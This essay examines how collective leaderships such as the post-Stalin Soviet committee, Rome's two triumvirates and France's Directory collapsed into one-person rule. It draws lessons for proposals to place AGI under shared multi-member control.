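# How collective leadership collapses into one-person rule, and what this means for shared control of AGI

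## What collective leadership is and how it can end

Collective leadership is rule by a small group in which no member can decide alone or remove the others at will. A handful of party officials ruled the Soviet Union this way for a few years after Stalin died in 1953. The military juntas of Argentina, Brazil and Nigeria and the communist leaderships of Laos, Vietnam and post-Mao China also did so at various times, according to *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), an article from the Washington research institute CNAS. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades, while in others one member ended up with all of the power.

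The limit on the group's size is somewhat arbitrary. The CIA's *Collective Leadership in the USSR* (1956) put it at five or six people, on the ground that larger committees tend to split into hostile camps. That seems too strict, since Yugoslavia's presidency had eight members and Switzerland's government has seven. The part of the definition about removal matters more. A leader can stand well above his colleagues and still be unable to remove them. Wesson's *The USSR* places Leonid Brezhnev in roughly that position in 1971. He spoke for the Soviet state abroad and had a modest personality cult, yet nobody had lost a place in the top circle since 1965. Gill's *Collective Leadership in Soviet Politics* (2018) grades leadership from "pure oligarchy" (1923–29) through a "predominant" leader to a "dominant" one, which Stalin became at some point between 1930 and 1953.

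In a plural executive, several people jointly hold the constitutional office of head of state or government. The best-known current example is the Swiss Federal Council, in place since 1848. Collective leadership can also exist without such an office, resting only on an understanding among colleagues. The Soviet general secretary, for instance, had no publicly defined powers and no fixed term, so his colleagues had no text to cite when he overstepped.

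Personalization is the process by which one leader takes over decisions and appointments that a group used to control. It can take years. Stalin became general secretary in 1922, but by Wesson's account only the purges of 1936–38 rid him of everyone who might dare to oppose him. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) treat personalization as a gradual process that occurs in democracies as well as dictatorships and need not end in personal rule. A power grab is a single step in that process, such as pushing out one fellow ruler or taking over one office. A purge is the leader's removal of members of the ruling group or senior officials, whatever the stated reason, and it need not involve killing. In 1957, for example, Nikita Khrushchev replaced ten of the fifteen members of the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called) after branding his opponents "antiparty".

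### The missing enforcer

People who jointly hold supreme power in a state may agree to share appointments or to take big decisions by vote, but if one of them breaks the agreement, there is no judge or police force above the group to make him keep it. Two business partners, by contrast, can take a dispute over their terms to a court that has power over both of them.

The members could in principle create such an enforcer. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain that they don't because anyone strong enough to enforce the bargain would also be a check on the power the members want to keep for themselves. If the leader cheats, almost the only punishment his colleagues have is to try to replace him. This is a crude punishment, because they may lose their posts or their lives if the attempt fails. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, adds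 that violence is always available as the final way to settle such a dispute, which makes misjudging it more dangerous. Political scientists have built formal models of when the threat of removal is enough to deter a leader.

The colleagues' motives are also mixed. In *Power Concentration*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) describe inner circles whose members all want the regime to survive but compete with one another for power and resources. Goodwill or fear can sustain a promise to share power for a while. After Stalin died, the memory of him helped greatly to sustain such a promise. But Wesson wrote that such understandings "lack legal effect and lose moral effect in altered circumstances". Memories of a dictator also fade, while people continue to experience the dullness of committee rule.

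Formal rules help somewhat. When a body meets on schedule and has known rules about membership and voting, everyone can more easily see when the leader breaks them. But Boix and Svolik argue that the rules keep the bargain stable only while the members could still credibly overthrow the leader. Once the balance of power has shifted far enough toward the leader, he can abandon the institution.

The difficulty is much milder for a plural executive in a working constitutional state, because the executive does not hold supreme power. Parliament elects the Swiss councillors and voters can overrule parliament, so a councillor who tried to take over the government would have to get past people he had not appointed. But an outside body does not guarantee protection, because it may side with the leader. In 1957 the Politburo outvoted Khrushchev and had apparently beaten him, according to ICPP's *Union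 of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1980), the Soviet entry in a comparative survey of political parties. He quickly called a meeting of the much larger Central Committee, which had authority over the Politburo and overturned its decision.

### Why people now read this history with AGI in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, describes it more loosely as "human-level AI across many cognitive capabilities". Some proposals would put a group in control of AGI, but one member could take over the group. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US Congress set up a board of technical experts with binding power to approve or refuse key steps, such as training a new model or widening a system's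 permissions. That board would be a multi-key body, a group whose members must jointly approve certain actions, by vote or by technical keys. *An international project to develop AGI*, a tentative sketch from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that nine founding countries vote according to their equity and ban frontier training runs outside the project. (If one country held most of the equity and a simple majority sufficed, it could decide alone, so the arrangement would not count as collective leadership.) Such groups only loosely resemble a politburo while legislatures and courts can still overrule whoever runs the AGI. The resemblance would be closer if AGI made its controllers so powerful that nobody outside could overrule them. Whether that would happen is uncertain. One possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is that bottlenecks slow progress, competitors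 soon catch up and not much changes.

### Four questions to ask of any shared leadership

If no enforcer stands above the group, the outcome depends heavily on who holds the practical means of control inside it and just below it. For each case it is worth asking:

1. Who chooses the members of the group, and who can remove them?
2. Who appoints the members' subordinates?
3. Who commands armed force?
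4. Who decides how long members serve and who succeeds them?

Control over membership comes closest to defining collective leadership. Wesson wrote that practically the first task of a new tyrant is to replace his former equals with people who depend on him. Once a leader can do that freely, the leadership is no longer collective. Committees left to themselves are bad at removing anyone. The Soviet Presidium that formed in July 1953 lost no members before June 1957 and added only two. This protects the members, but Wesson thought no such committee could last, because a group that cannot dismiss its exhausted members needs someone who can.

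An ambitious member of a collective leadership can fill lower posts with loyalists, whose careers depend on that member. These appointments are useful partly because they attract less attention than senior ones, and no single one looks like a seizure of power. In Wesson's account, Soviet bosses rose mainly by "forwarding" their friends, and hardly anyone could see this happening in the early stages. Lower appointments affect the top leadership when the people who hold those posts also sit in the body that elects it, as many Soviet regional party secretaries did.

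The coercive organs are the army, police, secret police and guard units. A constitution may name their commander, but they may obey somebody else. Nicolae Ceauşescu was the undisputed ruler of Romania in December 1989 when, as Svolik recounts, the army refused to keep using force against the protesters. Within three days he was under arrest. His conflict was with a crowd, but co-rulers in conflict with each other face the same uncertainty about whom the units will obey.

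Rules on terms and succession set a date when a leader must leave, so his colleagues don't have to organise a rebellion to remove him. They also make cheating visible, because everyone can tell when a term limit is removed. The Soviet system had no fixed term for its leader and no rule for replacing him, so each vacancy reopened the contest for power.

These questions overlap a good deal with the scheme in *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion* (Richter, Llanos and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the ways chief executives personalize power into the three mechanisms in its title. Choosing members and subordinates is personnel management, command of force bears on coercion, and changing terms or succession rules is one kind of institutional engineering. Another kind is moving decisions out of the old committee and into a new one that the leader chairs. This changes nobody's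 term and may not involve dismissing anyone, so observers need to watch for it separately. The paper illustrates its scheme with El Salvador, Ghana, South Korea and Zimbabwe during the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases show that the categories fit very different governments, but they can't show which mechanism matters most.

### Four ways it can end

The ending that gets the most attention is one-person rule, where the leader can remove the others and they can no longer remove him. Svolik calls an autocracy contested while the leader's allies can still credibly threaten a rebellion, and established once they can't. Established autocrats are rarely removed by their own inner circle. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, Muammar Qaddafi's with a popular uprising and Saddam Hussein's with a foreign invasion. By Svolik's test, Khrushchev never became an established autocrat, because the colleagues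 he had promoted removed him in 1964.

Collective leadership can also end in deadlock, with no member taking control. The members block one another until the group no longer decides anything, and the state it governs may break up. Yugoslavia's presidency went roughly this way in 1991. In other cases, deadlock may help an ambitious member take power.

Collective leadership can also be abolished lawfully. In 1966 Uruguay's voters replaced their nine-member National Council with a single president. This was not a collapse into one-person rule in the sense used here, because the president still faced a legislature, courts and an election. The number of people at the top is therefore a poor guide to how concentrated power is.

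Shared rule can also be restored after a dominant leader dies or falls. By Wesson's count, collective rule returned after Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev, and lasted five to seven years each time. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced in May 1953 that "Collectivity is the highest principle of party leadership". Wesson concluded that neither collective nor one-person rule could last in the Soviet system, which would keep alternating between them. Three successions in one country are weak evidence for such a law, and the dating is debatable, since Khrushchev beat his main rivals only four years after Stalin's death.

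In April 1956 the CIA analyst predicted that the post-Stalin committee would survive for at least four or five more years, barring major international upheavals, and then most probably give way to a power struggle ending in dictatorship. The struggle came fourteen months later. The winner became the dominant leader, but the others could still dismiss him. After they did, they went back to sharing power, under what Gill's chapter title calls a "Predominant Leader Within the Collective". The forecast was right about a struggle, wrong about the timing and perhaps half right about the outcome. Any account of how collective leadership ended also needs a date, because the answer for the Soviet Union is different in 1953, 1958 and 1965.

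### The trouble with studying famous collapses

The shared leaderships of Rome, revolutionary France, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and China are well known largely because something dramatic happened to them. They help show how a collapse works, but they are nearly useless for judging how often one happens, because a committee that governs uneventfully for a century and a half attracts little attention.

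The CIA memorandum is a small example of this problem. Among its historical parallels, it finds government by committee only in revolutions and emergencies: Cromwell's Protectorate, Robespierre's Committee of Public Safety, Russia under War Communism, and perhaps the Chinese Nationalists between 1925 and 1928. It sets aside Venice and the councils of antiquity as too different. It doesn't mention Switzerland or Uruguay, although Uruguay had a nine-member executive when the memorandum was written. The memorandum is about dictatorships, but a reader who took its list as a survey of shared rule would conclude that shared rule hardly exists in quiet times.

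Broader counts give a less gloomy picture, though none measures quite the right thing. Boix and Svolik describe single-ruler dictatorships as a minority, and point out that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party. Stalin's Soviet Union had both, so this surely overstates how much power was shared. CNAS reports that personalist regimes rose from 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010, which was still less than half. Svolik expects personal autocracy to be "rare but nevertheless systematic". In his data, regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Colleagues evidently do remove leaders often, but the figure leaves out every leader who died in office or left by a regular procedure, and those who had grown too strong to overthrow are likely to be among those omitted.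 It therefore can't be read as the odds that co-rulers will stop a takeover.

Comparing the collapses with plural executives that lasted, or that voters abolished, can at least rule out some explanations. France's Directory, Yugoslavia's presidency and the Swiss Federal Council all rotated the chair among their members, and only the Swiss council still exists, so rotation alone cannot explain its survival. Identifying what does explain it is harder, because most of the executives that lasted are in countries with independent courts and real elections, and it is difficult to separate the effects of a council's design from those of the institutions around it.

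## Rome: from two triumvirates to Augustus, 60–27 BC

Twice in the last decades of the Roman Republic, three men shared leadership of the state, and each time one of them ended up ruling alone. The first three, Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, had only an informal alliance. The second three, Mark Antony, Lepidus and Octavian, held office under a law that gave them almost absolute power for five years. Octavian outlasted both partners and became Augustus, the first emperor.

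The Republic already had shared rule. Voters elected two consuls every year, and each could obstruct the other. Ten tribunes could veto proposals, and most business went through the senate, a council of former officeholders. But the legions served under provincial governors, some of whom kept their commands for years.

### The private pact, 60–49 BC

Caesar, Pompey and Crassus each wanted something that the senate had blocked. Pompey, a hugely successful general, wanted land for his veterans and approval of the settlement he had imposed in the east. Crassus wanted relief for a group of businessmen who had bid too much for tax contracts. Caesar, the least powerful of the three, had won the consulship for 59 and needed allies to get anything out of it. Pompey and Crassus were rivals, so Caesar acted as the go-between. They reached their agreement some time between July 60 and January 59 and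 at first kept it secret. (The label "First Triumvirate" is much later. Its earliest known use dates from 1681, and many historians now avoid it.)

As consul, Caesar delivered what his partners wanted. When his fellow consul Bibulus tried to stop the land law, a mob threw him off the speakers' platform. Bibulus later withdrew to his house for the rest of the year, leaving Caesar to govern alone although the consulship still had two members. A friendly tribune then passed a law giving Caesar two provinces, Illyricum and Cisalpine Gaul (northern Italy), for five years, and the senate added Gaul beyond the Alps. Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia.

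The alliance of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus probably did not amount to collective leadership. The three men kept losing elections, and by 56 none of the recent consuls was a dependable friend. Pompey suspected Crassus of supporting Clodius, a politician whose gangs were harassing him. Caesar's enemies wanted to end his command. That summer Caesar met Crassus at Ravenna and Pompey at Luca, and they made a new bargain. Their allies blocked the elections until winter, when Caesar's soldiers came to Rome on leave. Pompey and Crassus then drove off the other candidates and became consuls for 55. A new law gave them Spain and Syria for five years, and they extended Caesar's command by another five. All three now had their own provinces and legions, unlike in 59.

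Crassus used his command to invade Parthia, the empire east of Syria, and died in 53 after losing much of his army at Carrhae. Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, had died the year before, and Pompey had declined Caesar's offer of a marriage to another of his relatives. Caesar and Pompey still cooperated. Pompey lent Caesar a legion. In 52, after months of rioting, Pompey became sole consul as an emergency measure and backed a law that let Caesar stand for office without coming to Rome. In 51 he opposed an early recall of Caesar from Gaul. But he was also making friends among Caesar's opponents, and he secured a five-year extension of his own command in Spain.

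Caesar and Pompey broke with each other in 50 BC over who would disarm first. Curio, a tribune allied with Caesar, proposed that both men give up their commands. The senate approved this overwhelmingly, but Pompey refused, and the senate had no way to make either general comply. Pompey later said he would accept, but by then Caesar's side did not trust him to follow through if Caesar went first. In January 49 Caesar rebelled. He won the war that followed and became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him in March 44.

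### Did the pact cause the civil war?

An old tradition traces the fall of the Roman Republic to the pact that Pompey, Crassus and Caesar made in 60 BC. The Roman historian Asinius Pollio began his history of the civil wars with it, and Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), treated it as the end of the free state. Jürgen von Ungern-Sternberg argues more specifically that political friendships were ordinary at Rome, but these three agreed that nothing should happen there that displeased any one of them, and no earlier trio had had the resources to attempt this.

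In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic*, Erich Gruen describes the pact between Pompey, Crassus and Caesar as an ordinary political friendship and blames the Republic's collapse on the long wars after Caesar's death. Amy Russell notes that the allies often failed at elections, and thinks much of the talk of tyranny came from opponents trying to split them up. Robert Morstein-Marx rejects even the name "First Triumvirate" because it is hard to use without implying a conspiracy against the Republic.

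The doubters seem to have the better case on the timing. The war began ten years after the pact, and Caesar and Pompey remained allies for more than three years after Crassus died. The immediate cause was a breakdown of trust in 50, though most people on both sides apparently did not want a war. But the pact helped arm both sides. Caesar got his Gallic command through the laws of 59 and 55, and Pompey got his Spanish command through the bargain of 56. Without those commands, a quarrel over Caesar's candidacy would probably have gone to the courts or the streets, as most Roman quarrels did.

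### The legal office of 43 BC

Caesar's heir was his great-nephew Octavian, then eighteen. In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, an autobiographical inscription usually called the *Res Gestae*, he claims to have raised an army on his own initiative and at his own expense. He first used it on the senate's behalf against Antony, who had been Caesar's fellow consul, but in August 43 he marched it on Rome and took the consulship.

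That autumn he met Antony and Lepidus, another of Caesar's generals, on a river island near modern Bologna. Each brought the same number of soldiers, left them at a distance and reportedly searched the others for daggers. Their armies were roughly equal, and all of them wanted help against Caesar's assassins, Brutus and Cassius, who were gathering forces in the east. They agreed to run the state together for five years and to fill its offices as they pleased. They also divided the western provinces:

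- Antony took Cisalpine Gaul and most of Gaul beyond the Alps.
- Lepidus took Spain and southern Gaul.
- Octavian took Africa, Sardinia and Sicily. This was the weakest share, because Sextus Pompey, a son of Caesar's old rival, had a fleet in those waters.

Antony's soldiers urged a marriage as well, so Octavian married Antony's stepdaughter Clodia.

The three then turned their agreement into law. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, they entered Rome on successive days, each with a bodyguard and a legion, and the tribune Publius Titius put his bill to an assembly surrounded by armed men. The lex Titia, passed on 27 November 43, let the triumvirs issue binding edicts, punish without appeal, and appoint magistrates and governors. It was modelled on the law that had made Sulla dictator some forty years earlier.

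The partners had divided power more than they had shared it, although formally they led as a full collective. Each picked his own governors and paid his own troops, so each could prepare for war against the others without asking anyone.

### The proscriptions

The triumvirs' first joint act was to publish proscriptions, lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward and whose property the state would confiscate. The lists included Cicero, the orator who had led the senate against Antony, although Octavian had thought highly of him. Appian reports that they also included brothers and uncles of the triumvirs and some of their own officers. Each triumvir had given up friends or relatives in exchange for having his enemies listed.

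Ancient writers disagree about how many people were proscribed. Appian gives about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the wealthy class just below the senate. His three successive lists of senators, with 17, 130 and 150 names, total 297. Livy gives 130 senators and Florus 140. Plutarch gives 200, slightly more than 200, and 300 in three biographies. The web article *Proscriptions* notes that Cassius Dio thought the total could not be recovered, partly because the lists kept changing.

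Some of this disagreement may arise because Livy counted only the senators who died, while Appian also counted those who escaped. The figure of 2,000 knights is the least reliable, since Appian's larger totals seem to include everyone killed or dispossessed up to 39 BC, whether or not they were on a list. François Hinard reviewed the evidence in 1985 and estimated that about 300 people were proscribed, roughly half of them senators. That looks like the safest estimate, though it is a reconstruction, and only about 160 victims are known by name.

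One motive for the killings was money. Brutus and Cassius were collecting the taxes of Asia, so the triumvirs were short of cash for the war, and Appian says that some victims died for owning a handsome villa. Whatever the motive, the killings also weakened the senate, the one body in Italy that had organised armies against Antony earlier that year. Its most active members were now dead, in hiding, or with Brutus or Sextus Pompey. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History* that by 39 BC the senate was ratifying everything the triumvirs had done since they formed what he calls "their oligarchy".

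The purge protected all three triumvirs from outsiders, but it also removed the people who might later have protected one triumvir from another. An independent senate might have helped Lepidus in 36 BC, when Octavian forced him out of the triumvirate.

### From Philippi to the removal of Lepidus

In 42 Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius at Philippi in northern Greece, while Lepidus stayed to guard Italy. Cassius Dio writes that with their main common enemy gone, the victors began to compete for what they had won together. They first redivided the empire without Lepidus. Octavian took Spain and Numidia, Antony took Gaul and Africa, and they agreed to let Lepidus have Africa if he complained. They wrote the terms down, sealed them and exchanged copies, so that either could prove a breach.

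The written compact was of little use without someone to judge disputes over it. The following year Antony's brother Lucius and his wife Fulvia fell out with Octavian over who would give the veterans their land and earn their gratitude. Octavian sent Clodia back to Fulvia, her mother. He also showed the compact to a group of senators and asked them to arbitrate, which achieved nothing. The veterans then met on the Capitol, had the compact read out, voted themselves arbitrators and summoned both sides to a hearing at the town of Gabii. Octavian agreed to go. Lucius and Fulvia stayed away and mocked the "senate in army boots", and the veterans ruled against them.

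The soldiers came closest to being an enforcer in this history, because the leaders could not fight without them. Their ruling did not prevent a war between Octavian and Lucius, which Octavian won by starving Lucius out of Perusia (modern Perugia). But in 40 BC, when Antony landed at Brundisium and Octavian's garrison refused to let him in, the troops on both sides pressed for terms and got them. Antony kept the east, Octavian had most of the west, and Lepidus kept Africa. Antony, now a widower, married Octavian's sister Octavia. However, the soldiers wanted land, pay and no battles against old comrades, and they had no particular wish to keep three men in power.

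Lepidus lost his power in 36 BC, although his legal position was as good as his partners', because a law had renewed the triumvirate in 37 for another five years. He brought an army from Africa to help Octavian against Sextus Pompey in Sicily, and after the victory he accepted the surrender of Sextus's legions. Now commanding both forces, he offered to give up Sicily and Africa in return for his old provinces, Spain and southern Gaul. Octavian walked into Lepidus's camp almost unaccompanied and won over the soldiers. He then stripped Lepidus of his provinces and his place in the triumvirate, and sent him into retirement. Lepidus kept his life, property and title of chief priest.

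Lepidus may have failed simply because he had missed the victory at Philippi and could offer troops little that Octavian could not match. Cassius Dio blames laziness, perhaps unfairly, since he was writing more than two centuries later and knew who had lost. Antony could not have intervened in time because he was far away on a campaign against Parthia that cost him about a third of his army.

### Are three partners steadier than two?

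The usual argument for three partners rather than two is that if one grows too strong, the other two can combine against him. A third partner can also mediate. With only two, every gain for one is a loss for the other, and there is no third partner to restore the balance. Russell explains the end of the First Triumvirate this way, saying that Crassus's death put Caesar and Pompey in direct competition.

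The dates give this some support. The first group lasted about six years with three members and the second nearly seven, and in both cases the remaining two were at war within about five years of losing the third. But these are only two cases, and the details fit the argument less well. The first pact had almost collapsed by 56, with all three men alive and Crassus apparently working against Pompey. During the second, there was a civil war in Italy and a siege at Brundisium while Lepidus was still a member. After Philippi, two of the partners combined against the weakest, whereas the argument depends on their combining against the strongest. Dio thought it hard for "three men, or even two" of equal rank to stay in agreement once they had won so much by war.

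A third partner probably helps preserve shared rule only if he has forces that will stay loyal to him and is willing to change sides. Crassus had such forces for about two years, and Lepidus never really did. Between 40 and 36 BC, the man who came closest to holding the balance of power was Sextus Pompey, who was not a triumvir. Both Octavian and Antony courted him, and Antony seems to have been in no hurry to see him destroyed while Sextus's fleet kept Octavian busy. Octavian destroyed that fleet and removed Lepidus from power within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which loss mattered more to what followed.

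Marriage was also supposed to stabilise the alliance. *A framework of negotiation and reconciliation*, a study of how the triumvirs made their deals, argues that personal and family diplomacy took the place of constitutional procedure, potentially at its expense. This sometimes worked, as when Octavia apparently persuaded Antony to support her brother in 37. But Octavian had divorced Clodia as soon as the alliance with her family became a burden, and Antony later divorced Octavia. These marriages publicly showed good relations and gave each side a mediator, but they did not make the consequences of a breach serious enough to prevent one.

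### Octavian against Antony, 36–30 BC

After Philippi most people would have expected Antony to prevail over Octavian. He had won the battle, he held the rich eastern provinces, and his deputies controlled Gaul. Octavian had to take land from Italian owners to give to veterans, which made him hated for a while but kept him in Italy, near the recruits and the senate. When Antony's governor in Gaul died in 40, Octavian occupied the province. After 36 he also held Africa and Sicily.

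Octavian then gradually provoked a quarrel with Antony. Antony had lent him 120 ships in return for a promise of 20,000 soldiers. Octavian sent back about half the ships and 2,000 men, with Antony's Roman wife, Octavia, as the envoy, so that Antony had to accept the insult or turn her away. Antony's relationship with Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, gave Octavian more to use against him, especially after a ceremony in 34 BC in which Antony crowned their children as eastern monarchs.

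The triumvirate's legal term ran out at the end of 33, which made little difference. The first term had already lapsed at the end of 38, and all three men had stayed on until the renewal. In 32 one of the new consuls attacked Octavian in public. Octavian drove both consuls out of Rome by force, and several hundred senators left with them to join Antony. Scholars disagree about whether Octavian still held a lawful office after the term expired. Some hold that a triumvir legally kept his powers until he laid them down, even if his term had ended. In *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae*, Frolov (2024) questions that view and stresses that contemporaries saw the office as a temporary formal cover for personal power that would outlast it. Frolov's reading fits what happened, since both Octavian and Antony kept their armies when the term ended.

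Octavian next published what he said was Antony's will, which asked for burial in Alexandria and gave Roman lands to Cleopatra's children. He may have invented parts of it. He organised an oath of loyalty to himself, had Antony stripped of his legal position, and declared war on Cleopatra alone to make it look like a foreign war. In 31 his admiral Agrippa captured harbours along the Greek coast and helped cut off Antony's supplies. Antony and Cleopatra tried to break out by sea at Actium on 2 September. They escaped with some of their ships, and most of the forces they left behind surrendered. Octavian took Alexandria the next summer, and Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves.

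### The settlement of 27 BC

Octavian now had no partner and no rival army, but he needed to stay in power without being assassinated like Caesar. In January 27 BC he formally gave back his emergency powers, and the senate then named him Augustus. In his inscription, the *Res Gestae*, he describes the handover as transferring the Republic "from my power to the authority of the senate and the Roman people". He says that afterwards he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office. These claims are carefully worded, and the ancient-history website Livius classes the inscription as propaganda.

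Augustus's claim that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office is close to true. In 27 BC he was one of two consuls, and the other had the same formal powers. Elections continued and the senate met. But the claim leaves out the separate command that the senate gave him that year, for ten years, over a group of provinces including Spain, Gaul and Syria, where most of the legions were. Other senators governed the quieter provinces. The ten-year limit was legally binding, but the senate renewed the command each time it ran out, until he died in AD 14.

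## France: from the five-member Directory to Bonaparte, 1795–1804

In August 1795 the National Convention, the assembly that had governed France since 1792, adopted a constitution with a five-member executive called the Directory. The Convention's members had good reason to fear concentrated power. The Committee of Public Safety, which they had elected, had run the Terror of 1793–94, and they had overthrown its most famous member, Robespierre, partly in fear for their own lives. The Directory governed until November 1799, when General Napoleon Bonaparte seized power with the help of two of the five Directors. He became emperor in 1804.

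### A constitution written to prevent one-person rule

Each Roman triumvir had commanded his own army, but *La Constitution du 5 fructidor an III*, the French constitution of 1795, barred the Directors from commanding troops while in office and for two years afterwards. The Directors appointed the commanding generals and decided where the troops went, but no general could command all the armies at once. The Directors also needed the legislature's permission to bring troops within about 60 kilometres of it.

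The two chambers of the legislature chose the Directors together. For each vacancy, the Council of Five Hundred drew up a list of ten names by secret ballot, and the 250-member Council of Ancients picked one. One Director left every year, chosen by lot for the first four years, and had to wait five years before he could return. The chair passed to a different Director every three months. Directors had to be at least forty, close relatives could not serve together, and decisions required at least three members to be present. Perhaps partly because of these rules, none of the thirteen men who served as Directors ever became sole ruler.

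The constitution's weak point was that neither the Directors nor the chambers could lawfully remove the other over a political dispute or call an early election. The Directors could not dissolve the chambers, veto a law or submit a drafted bill. The chambers could not dismiss a Director over his policies. They could only impeach him for crimes such as treason or embezzlement and send him before a High Court. Voters replaced a third of each chamber every year, so the Directors could face a hostile majority within a year or two. Amending the constitution was far too slow to help, because both chambers had to approve a proposal on three occasions, at least three years apart, before a revision assembly could meet.

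Emmanuel Sieyès, the Revolution's best-known constitutional theorist, had seen part of this problem. In July 1795 he proposed a "constitutional jury" of 108 members to hear complaints that someone had broken the constitution, but the Convention rejected it. The constitution's final article instead entrusts the document to the loyalty of officeholders and, in CHNM's translation, *Constitution of the Year III (1795)*, "to the vigilance of fathers of families, to wives and mothers". The jury might not have changed much, since it would have had no soldiers to enforce its rulings.

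### Fructidor, Floréal and Prairial

Royalists and moderate conservatives won most of the contested seats in the spring elections of 1797, and the chambers made one of their sympathisers, Barthélemy, a Director. Three of his colleagues, Barras, Reubell and La Révellière-Lépeaux, believed that the new majority meant to restore the monarchy. Some of its members did, and General Pichegru, whom the Five Hundred had elected president, had been in secret contact with the exiled royal family's agents. But many others seem to have wanted only peace and milder laws, and the fifth Director, Carnot, thought the government could work with them.

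The three Directors could not lawfully overrule the voters, so they turned to generals. They first called on Hoche, whose troops caused an outcry in July by entering the forbidden zone around Paris. Bonaparte, then commanding in Italy, sent them his subordinate Augereau. On 4 September 1797 (18 Fructidor) Augereau's soldiers occupied the legislature and arrested Barthélemy and Pichegru, while Carnot escaped. The remaining deputies annulled the elections in 49 departments, which unseated about 177 of their colleagues, and sentenced 65 people to deportation.

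The three Directors now owed their position to the army, and to Bonaparte in particular. The following month he made peace with Austria at Campo Formio on terms that departed from his instructions. The Directors disliked the treaty but ratified it, probably because disowning him would have been dangerous.

In 1798 the opposition came from the left. Belissa and Bosc estimate in *Le Consulat de Bonaparte* that the neo-Jacobins, who were radical republicans, won about a hundred seats. On 11 May (22 Floréal), at the Directors' urging, the sitting deputies passed a law excluding 106 of the newly elected ones. The Directors needed no soldiers this time, because the purge of Fructidor had already given them cooperative chambers. The law therefore increased their dependence on generals only indirectly. After annulling two elections in a row, they could hardly claim to represent the voters, and few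 people would defend them against someone with troops.

The chambers moved against the Directory in 1799, when France was losing a war against Austria, Russia and Britain and voters had again elected many opponents of the government. Sieyès, who had just become a Director, sided with the deputies, as did Barras. The chambers first removed the Director Treilhard on a technicality. A former deputy had to wait a year before joining the Directory, and Archontology's *France* calculates that Treilhard was ineligible until 19 May 1798. The chambers had elected him four days before that date, and he had served for thirteen months. On 18 June 1799 (30 Prairial) two more Directors, La Révellière and Merlin, resigned under threat of impeachment.

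Several generals had pressed for this change because they resented the civilian commissioners the Directory had sent to supervise them. One general, Championnet, was awaiting court martial for expelling a commissioner from Naples. The new government freed him and gave him another army. It also made General Moulin a Director and General Bernadotte minister of war. Sieyès wanted to go further and replace the constitution. Lawful revision would have taken years, so he looked for a general to help him. His first choice, Joubert, died in battle in August.

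### The coup of 18–19 Brumaire

Acting without orders, Bonaparte left his army in Egypt and landed in France in October 1799. At thirty he was ten years too young to be a Director. He and Sieyès disliked each other, but Sieyès needed a general and Bonaparte needed allies inside the government. They planned to follow the constitution as far as they could. The Ancients could move the legislature to another town, presumably to protect it from Parisian crowds, and neither the Five Hundred nor the Directors could block the move.

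Early on 9 November (18 Brumaire) the conspirators called the Ancients together without notifying some of the deputies they expected to object. They warned of a Jacobin plot but produced no real evidence of one. The Ancients ordered both chambers to meet from noon the next day at the palace of Saint-Cloud, west of Paris, and put Bonaparte in command of all the troops in the Paris region.

Lombard de Langres printed the decree in *Le dix-huit Brumaire* soon after the coup. The decree cites as its authority articles 102 to 104 of the constitution, which allow the move but give no power to appoint a commander. That power belonged to the Directory. In his order of the day, Bonaparte also claimed command of the Directors' own guard, which the decree does not mention.

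Meanwhile Sieyès and his ally Ducos resigned from the Directory as planned. Barras, under pressure from the former foreign minister Talleyrand, signed a resignation letter that someone else had drafted and left Paris with a cavalry escort. The other two Directors, Gohier and Moulin, refused to resign, so General Moreau's soldiers confined them to their residence. Even if they had been free, they could not have made a valid decision, because the Directory needed a quorum of three.

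The next day nearly went wrong for the conspirators. The Five Hundred did not open their session at Saint-Cloud until half past one, which gave suspicious deputies time to talk. One of the conspirators, Gaudin, proposed a committee on how to save the Republic. Other deputies insisted that everyone first swear loyalty to the constitution, one by one, which took up much of the afternoon. When Barras's resignation arrived, the deputies began discussing when to draw up a list of candidates to replace him, as the constitution required. The conspirators needed them to accept instead that the Directory no longer existed.

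Bonaparte grew impatient. He gave a rambling speech to the Ancients and then walked in on the Five Hundred. Deputies crowded round him shouting "down with the dictator", and some demanded a vote to declare him an outlaw, which would have allowed his execution without trial. Grenadiers pulled him out of the hall. His brother Lucien, who was presiding, later signed minutes that describe deputies attacking Bonaparte with pistols and daggers. The minutes plainly give the winners' version. Historians generally doubt that there were daggers, but the story gave Bonaparte an excuse to use force.

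Lucien refused to hold the vote, threw off his official robe and left with the help of soldiers. He then told the troops outside, as president of the Five Hundred, that armed assassins were terrorising the majority. This probably saved the coup, because the legislature's own guard had been hesitating and he gave them a reason to believe they were protecting the legislature by clearing it. General Murat led soldiers into the hall, and the deputies fled, some through the windows.

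At nine that evening Lucien reassembled part of the Five Hundred, almost certainly a minority, though the minutes record a majority. Those present thanked the troops, expelled about sixty colleagues, and replaced the Directory with three provisional consuls: Bonaparte, Sieyès and Ducos. Corréard writes in *La France sous le Consulat* that the three victors hurried to make these events look legal.

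### How three consuls became one

The provisional consuls were formally equal and took turns presiding for about six weeks. Sieyès had expected to design the next constitution. He proposed a well-paid figurehead with two consuls below him to govern, but Bonaparte would not accept the ornamental post. The resulting text, *Constitution du 22 Frimaire An VIII* (13 December 1799), kept three consuls but gave nearly all the power to the first.

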